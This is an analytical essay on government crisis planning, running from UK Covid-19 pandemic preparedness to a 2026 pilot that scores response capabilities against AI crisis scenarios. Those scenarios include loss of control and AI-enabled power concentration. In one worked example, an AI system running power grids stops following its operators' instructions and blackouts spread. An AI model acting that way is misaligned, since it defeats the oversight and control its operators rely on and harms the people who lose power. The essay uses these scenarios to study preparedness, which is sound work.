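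Each assumption a team makes to justify its work can further narrow the futures it plans for. A team might assume that alignment is solvable because otherwise its research is pointless, and then that there is plenty of time because otherwise it can't finish. If each assumption has an independent 50% chance of being true, the team is planning for a quarter of possible futures. If its project helps only in those futures, it would have to do four times as much good in them to match the expected benefit of a project that helps equally in all futures.

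## Government crisis planning, from influenza to AI

Governments can also plan for too narrow a range of futures, sometimes without noticing. Before 2020 the UK planned for one kind of pandemic, influenza. Baroness Hallett's public inquiry into the UK's handling of Covid-19 examined this planning in its first report. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, although many people in Britain and abroad had thought it one of the best-prepared countries in the world.

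### Britain's influenza plan

British officials represented each type of danger with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and they had two for infectious disease. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, while any other new disease would make 2,000 people ill and kill 200. By June 2023, more than 225,000 deaths in the UK had involved Covid-19, over a thousand times the 200 deaths in the scenario that covered it.

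The two scenarios led to separate preparations. For rare and dangerous diseases such as Ebola, health officials traced each patient's contacts and isolated the sick, but only on a small scale. England's four new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds between them. For influenza, officials planned to cope with mass illness. Hallett found that neither set of preparations suited Covid-19, which spread on the scale of a pandemic but called for tracing and isolation that nobody had prepared on that scale. There had been warnings, including a 2016 exercise in which officials simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and identified 12 actions, one of which included a plan for expanding testing.

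Officials writing the pandemic strategy in 2011 assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever the government did, so planning for more viruses would not have been enough. They aimed to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that failing to plan for prevention was a bigger error than planning for influenza. Hancock had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, so he is not a neutral witness, but the Oxford epidemiologist Christophe Fraser made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*. He considered the plans just as unfit for influenza, because they left out the possibility of holding back a wave of infection while scientists prepared vaccines. Silent spread doesn't explain the failure either, because Hallett's table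 of past outbreaks records widespread infection without symptoms in every influenza pandemic since 1918.

Some preparations for influenza did carry over to Covid-19. The 2011 strategy included advice to wash hands, stay at home and limit close contact, all of which the government used in 2020. Martin Hibberd of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine told the Science Media Centre that much influenza planning would apply to other infections, though not to all. Peter Horby of Oxford welcomed Hallett's call for more "hibernated" studies, which researchers design in advance and adapt to whatever disease appears, saying that such studies had worked well.

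But ministers abandoned most of the strategy and improvised a lockdown. The Treasury had no plan for the economic effects of a lockdown, and officials later attributed a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020 partly to it. A response to one emergency can cause another, so a government has to test its responses as well as the dangers.

Thomas House, a statistician at the University of Manchester, rejects the claim that Britain prepared for influenza and not for Covid-19. He points out that American planners had proposed something like a lockdown years earlier and then shelved it, amid serious doubts about whether it would work and how much harm it would do. Planning for more viruses wouldn't have settled those doubts.

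Hallett recommends that officials assess a range of scenarios for each type of danger and give less weight to how likely each one is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit in charge of the assessments, told the Inquiry that her unit didn't have the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, said that nobody can keep a ready-made response for every eventuality, but that some general capabilities are useful in many of them. A government can prepare those shared capabilities without writing a full plan for each scenario.

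### The American list of fifteen

In the 2000s, the United States government used 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out what the country needed to be able to do in an emergency. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities toward terrorist attacks.

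Suppose one capability helps in all 12 terrorism scenarios and none of the other three, while another helps in six of the terrorism scenarios and all of the other three. Counting scenarios puts the first capability ahead, 12 to 9. But if terrorism as a whole deserved only half the weight, the first would score 50% and the second 75%. The list can therefore produce the wrong ranking even if nobody assigns probabilities, because most of its scenarios involve terrorism.

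According to Mengesha and colleagues, the same scenarios were still shaping the American list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in 2003, is a more systematic way to test plans under deep uncertainty. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) describes it as taking possible strategies and finding each one's weaknesses by testing it against hundreds of plausible futures, instead of starting from a disputed forecast.

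1. The planners list their options. One is a hospital plan, with extra beds and a stock of drugs. The other is a tracing plan, with enough tests and staff to follow up 10,000 new cases a day. They agree that a plan succeeds if it keeps deaths below 50,000.
2. They test both plans in a computer model of 200 futures. The futures differ in how deadly the virus is, how fast it spreads, whether people pass it on before they feel ill, and whether existing drugs work. The hospital plan succeeds in 70 futures and the tracing plan in 110.
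3. They look for what the failures have in common. In 75 of the tracing plan's 90 failures, the virus spreads so fast that cases exceed 10,000 a day within a month.
4. They revise the plan and test it again. They add contracts that let private laboratories expand testing tenfold, and the plan now succeeds in 160 futures. For the other 40 they prepare emergency limits on gatherings, and choose a warning sign in advance, such as cases doubling every three days.

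Success in 160 of 200 futures doesn't mean an 80% chance of success, because the planners chose which futures to include. But with this method they don't have to predict the next pandemic, only judge whether the 40 futures in which the plan fails are likely enough to justify further spending.

### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues applied these ideas to AI in August 2026. They argue that governments mostly rank AI dangers by likelihood and impact and then prepare for the worst, and that this works poorly when experts disagree so widely. The UK's national security risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

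They chose four classes of threat: loss of control, power concentration (including AI-enabled coups), biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each class, they picked three two-way distinctions and looked for a scenario to fit every combination, so that they wouldn't just collect the scenarios that came to mind.

| Class | Distinctions between scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many hold the AI; harm is tangible or intangible; AI has or hasn't begun improving itself |
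| Power concentration | Somebody intends the outcome or not; the user has authority or not; AI acts alone or a person approves |
| AI and biology | Intended or not; authorised or not; few or many hold the AI |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or not; few or many hold the AI; AI acts alone or a person approves |

Three two-way distinctions give eight combinations for each of the four classes, so there should be 32 scenarios. The paper gives lower totals, 28 in its discussion of limitations and 29 in a chart caption. The results fit 28 best. Two of the reported shares are 0.04 and 0.32, which match 1/28 and 9/28 after rounding, and no whole number of scenarios out of 29 or 32 gives 0.32. If 28 is right, four of the 32 combinations have no scenario.

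The researchers then listed 65 response capabilities a government might need in a crisis. Each pairs an action with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means cutting off AI systems already in use.

### One capability through the matrix

Suppose an AI system that helps run power grids in many countries stops following its operators' instructions, and blackouts spread. The following scores are invented, but Mengesha and colleagues used the same procedure.

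A rater first decides what the capability means in the scenario. Here, containing the deployment means ordering grid companies to disconnect the AI and run the grids by hand. The rater then looks for the earliest moment when the order is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the order could reach its target. In the first week, engineers see only unexplained faults, so the government has no reason to act. On day ten, they trace the faults to the AI, and the rater scores the capability as if the government used it then.

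Three of the ratings are yes-or-no gates, and the other two use scales from 1 to 3:

| Question | Score in the example |
|---|---|
| Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes |
| Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time? | No, because it needs legal powers and trained crews |
| Necessary: would the response fail without it? | Yes |
| Effectiveness: how much would it change the crisis? | 3, because it stops the blackouts spreading |
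| Externalities: how much harm would it do to others? | 2, because manual control causes temporary power cuts |

The researchers also rate each scenario's severity as national, globally catastrophic or existential. Suppose this one is globally catastrophic. The five decision rules, each representing a strategy that a government might adopt, can now be applied to the capability.

| Rule | What a capability needs | Example |
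|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities no higher than 2 | Passes |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities no higher than 2 | Passes |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 | Fails |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | Passes |
| Worst-case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, in an existential scenario | Fails |

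Raters repeat this for every scenario. A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes that rule. In the real pilot, containing deployment passed the decisive-only rule in 32% of scenarios, the highest share of any capability.

The definitions still need some work. A footnote extends the worst-case rule to global catastrophes, which would let the example pass. The load-bearing rule is called minimax, but it doesn't compare losses as minimax regret does. More importantly, none of the five rules uses the deployable gate. A capability could therefore rank first even if any competent government could improvise it and money spent preparing it would achieve little. Planners have to read the ranking together with that gate.

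### What thirteen capabilities showed

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one. The researchers assigned the scores themselves and say they don't hold strongly to the results. Covering all 65 capabilities across 28 scenarios would mean rating 1,820 pairs, with up to five ratings for each, and then checking the ratings. The team tried using language models as raters, but says that researchers would need to compare the models' ratings with experts' judgements before relying on them.

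Coordination ranked high under most of the rules, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries in the lead. If this result held up in a larger study, a government could start with coordination before deciding how much risk to accept or whose forecast to believe. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios, because coordination helps in many crises but rarely ends one.

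This agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks. All five require effectiveness of at least 2, and several share other conditions too, so a capability that passes one will often pass another. The rules also all use scores from the same few people, so they would produce similar rankings even if those scores were mistaken.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no realistic substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of these capabilities might effectively have none. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be only 28%. Raising that to 90% would require each to have a more than 99% chance of working. This is another case of the threshold problem, because a government that spreads its money thinly over the 12 may get no protection.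 Mengesha and colleagues' conclusion may be too strong, however, because raters also counted capabilities that were only partly effective, and a response with one part missing could still reduce the damage.

The pilot also suggests that governments can improvise least in loss-of-control scenarios, where 62% of the pairs involved a capability that the government would need but couldn't put together in time. The figure was 57% for power concentration. It was lower for biology (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could do some of the work.

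Four capabilities were needed only in existential scenarios. All four were containment measures, which would cut off computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. They are a form of insurance, and there are few enough for a government to estimate the cost of each. But the pilot covered only 13 capabilities, so a complete study could find many more of this kind.

### Hidden weights and missing costs

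Mengesha and colleagues gave every scenario the same weight so that the results wouldn't depend on forecasts. They acknowledge that the choice of scenarios therefore determines the weighting. The four classes contain roughly the same number of scenarios, so each gets about a quarter of the influence. The seven existential scenarios also get about a quarter. A collapse of AI investment and mass job loss get none because neither is among the four classes, so unemployment insurance would look useless however well it worked. When two scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers kept the more severe one, which further increases the influence of severe outcomes.

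Choosing the distinctions in advance improves on the American list because it makes these decisions visible. Other people can object to a class or add a distinction and see whether the ranking changes. But somebody still has to decide whether an accidental biological disaster should count as much as a deliberate one.

A ranking also isn't enough to divide a budget, because the ratings don't include what each capability costs, which ones work only in combination, or how much harm each prevents. Suppose one capability helps in 20 of the 28 scenarios and costs £100 million. Two others help in 12 each, with no overlap, and cost £50 million each. The first capability ranks highest, but a government with £100 million would cover 24 scenarios by buying the other two.

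### Weights from 272 experts

One alternative to equal weights is to ask experts for probabilities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm of different sizes by 2030. They did this once for business as usual and once for a world in which governments and companies take "pragmatic" steps against the risks.

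| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are hard to turn into weights for the pilot because the survey has one category for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%, while the pilot has separate classes for biology and cyberattacks. The pilot's other two classes have closer equivalents. Loss of control roughly matches misalignment, at 17%, and power concentration roughly matches power centralisation, at 18%. If a planner splits the 21% evenly between biology and cyberattacks, each gets 19% of the total weight, well below loss of control at 30%. If the planner gives each the full 21%, each gets 27% of the total, above loss of control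 at 22%.

The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the risks together, because they didn't ask about the chance that several happen. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each of those 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if the catastrophes only ever happened together.

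The survey's probabilities also don't distinguish between catastrophes of different severity. A catastrophe in the survey could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is only about a third of 1% of US GDP. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion figure. Human extinction falls into the same category. A planner who used these probabilities as weights would treat all these outcomes as equally bad.

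The estimates describe what the experts believe, and nobody has shown that events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The experts rated only risks within their own expertise, and people who study a danger may be inclined to rate it highly. The second scenario also doesn't show which risks respond best to effort. The chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high, but those had further to fall, and each expert could imagine different "pragmatic" steps. The survey is more useful for finding risks that a plan has left out. The pilot omitted inequality and unemployment, and the experts still gave that class an 11% chance of catastrophe after pragmatic steps, which is a good reason to add it.

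### Weights from insurance underwriting

Another possible source of weights for the scenarios is underwriters, the people who decide what risks an insurer will cover and at what price. Unlike experts in a survey, insurers lose money if they are wrong. Scenario writers would describe a chain of events, and the underwriters would estimate who would lose money at each step and how much the insurer would have to pay.

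An outsider can't work out the probability of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid from the price of insurance alone. Suppose an insurer charges £15 million a year for £500 million of cover against such an attack. If half the premium pays for costs, profit and a margin for uncertainty, the other £7.5 million covers expected claims, which implies a 1.5% chance each year of an attack that would use up the whole £500 million. If the insurer is so unsure that costs, profit and margin take up 80% of the premium, the implied chance is only 0.6%.

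Underwriting may still improve the scenarios, because a contract has to state exactly what event triggers a payment, and "AI disrupts the grid" is too vague to insure. But insurance prices would be a poor guide to how much weight the most important dangers deserve. An insurer limits what it will pay, so losses beyond that limit don't affect the premium. After a permanent seizure of power, the courts might not enforce the contract, and after human extinction nobody would be left to claim. A government that relied on insurance prices would therefore give too much weight to cyberattacks and too little to existential catastrophes.

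Mengesha suggests creating a public registry of scenarios, where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file the action each would take if a particular warning sign appeared. Bonds or insurance would back these promises, and anyone who failed to act would forfeit the money. This would give companies a reason to keep their promises without requiring anyone to agree on how likely each scenario is.

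### AI Scenarios 2030 and government practice

The UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. It describes five possible worlds, including a "Take-off" and a "Slow Burn", to help policymakers think about how AI might develop. Mengesha and colleagues see it as a useful step, but say it doesn't work out what a government would need to be able to do in those worlds.

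They checked their own scenarios against the five worlds and judged that each could happen in two or more of them, at least in a weakened form. They take this as evidence that the capabilities they identified are relevant to futures the government already considers possible. But this doesn't show those worlds are likely. Only about 14% of the scenarios fit the Slow Burn, so if AI develops that way, most of the specialised preparation would go unused. Capabilities that also help in ordinary emergencies would lose less of their value.

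The UK already assesses its general ability to respond to emergencies. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of its response capabilities, and for the first time a "red team" looked for weaknesses in the assessment. This resembles the approach Hallett recommended after Covid-19, but it doesn't test those capabilities against a wide set of AI crises. The national risk register still treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than as a possible sudden emergency. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues wrote that planning by capability had yet to be applied seriously to AI.

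New reporting laws make government crisis planning more pressing, because an incident report does little good if the officials who receive it can't find the cause or stop the harm. California has required AI developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

Mengesha and colleagues would start by naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. They cite research by Chatham House, a London policy institute, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19 rather than before them. This would cost little and doesn't depend on any forecast, but somebody has to be in charge of it. The Cabinet Office led the 2026 assessment, but no UK body is responsible for working out what AI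 crises would require across departments.
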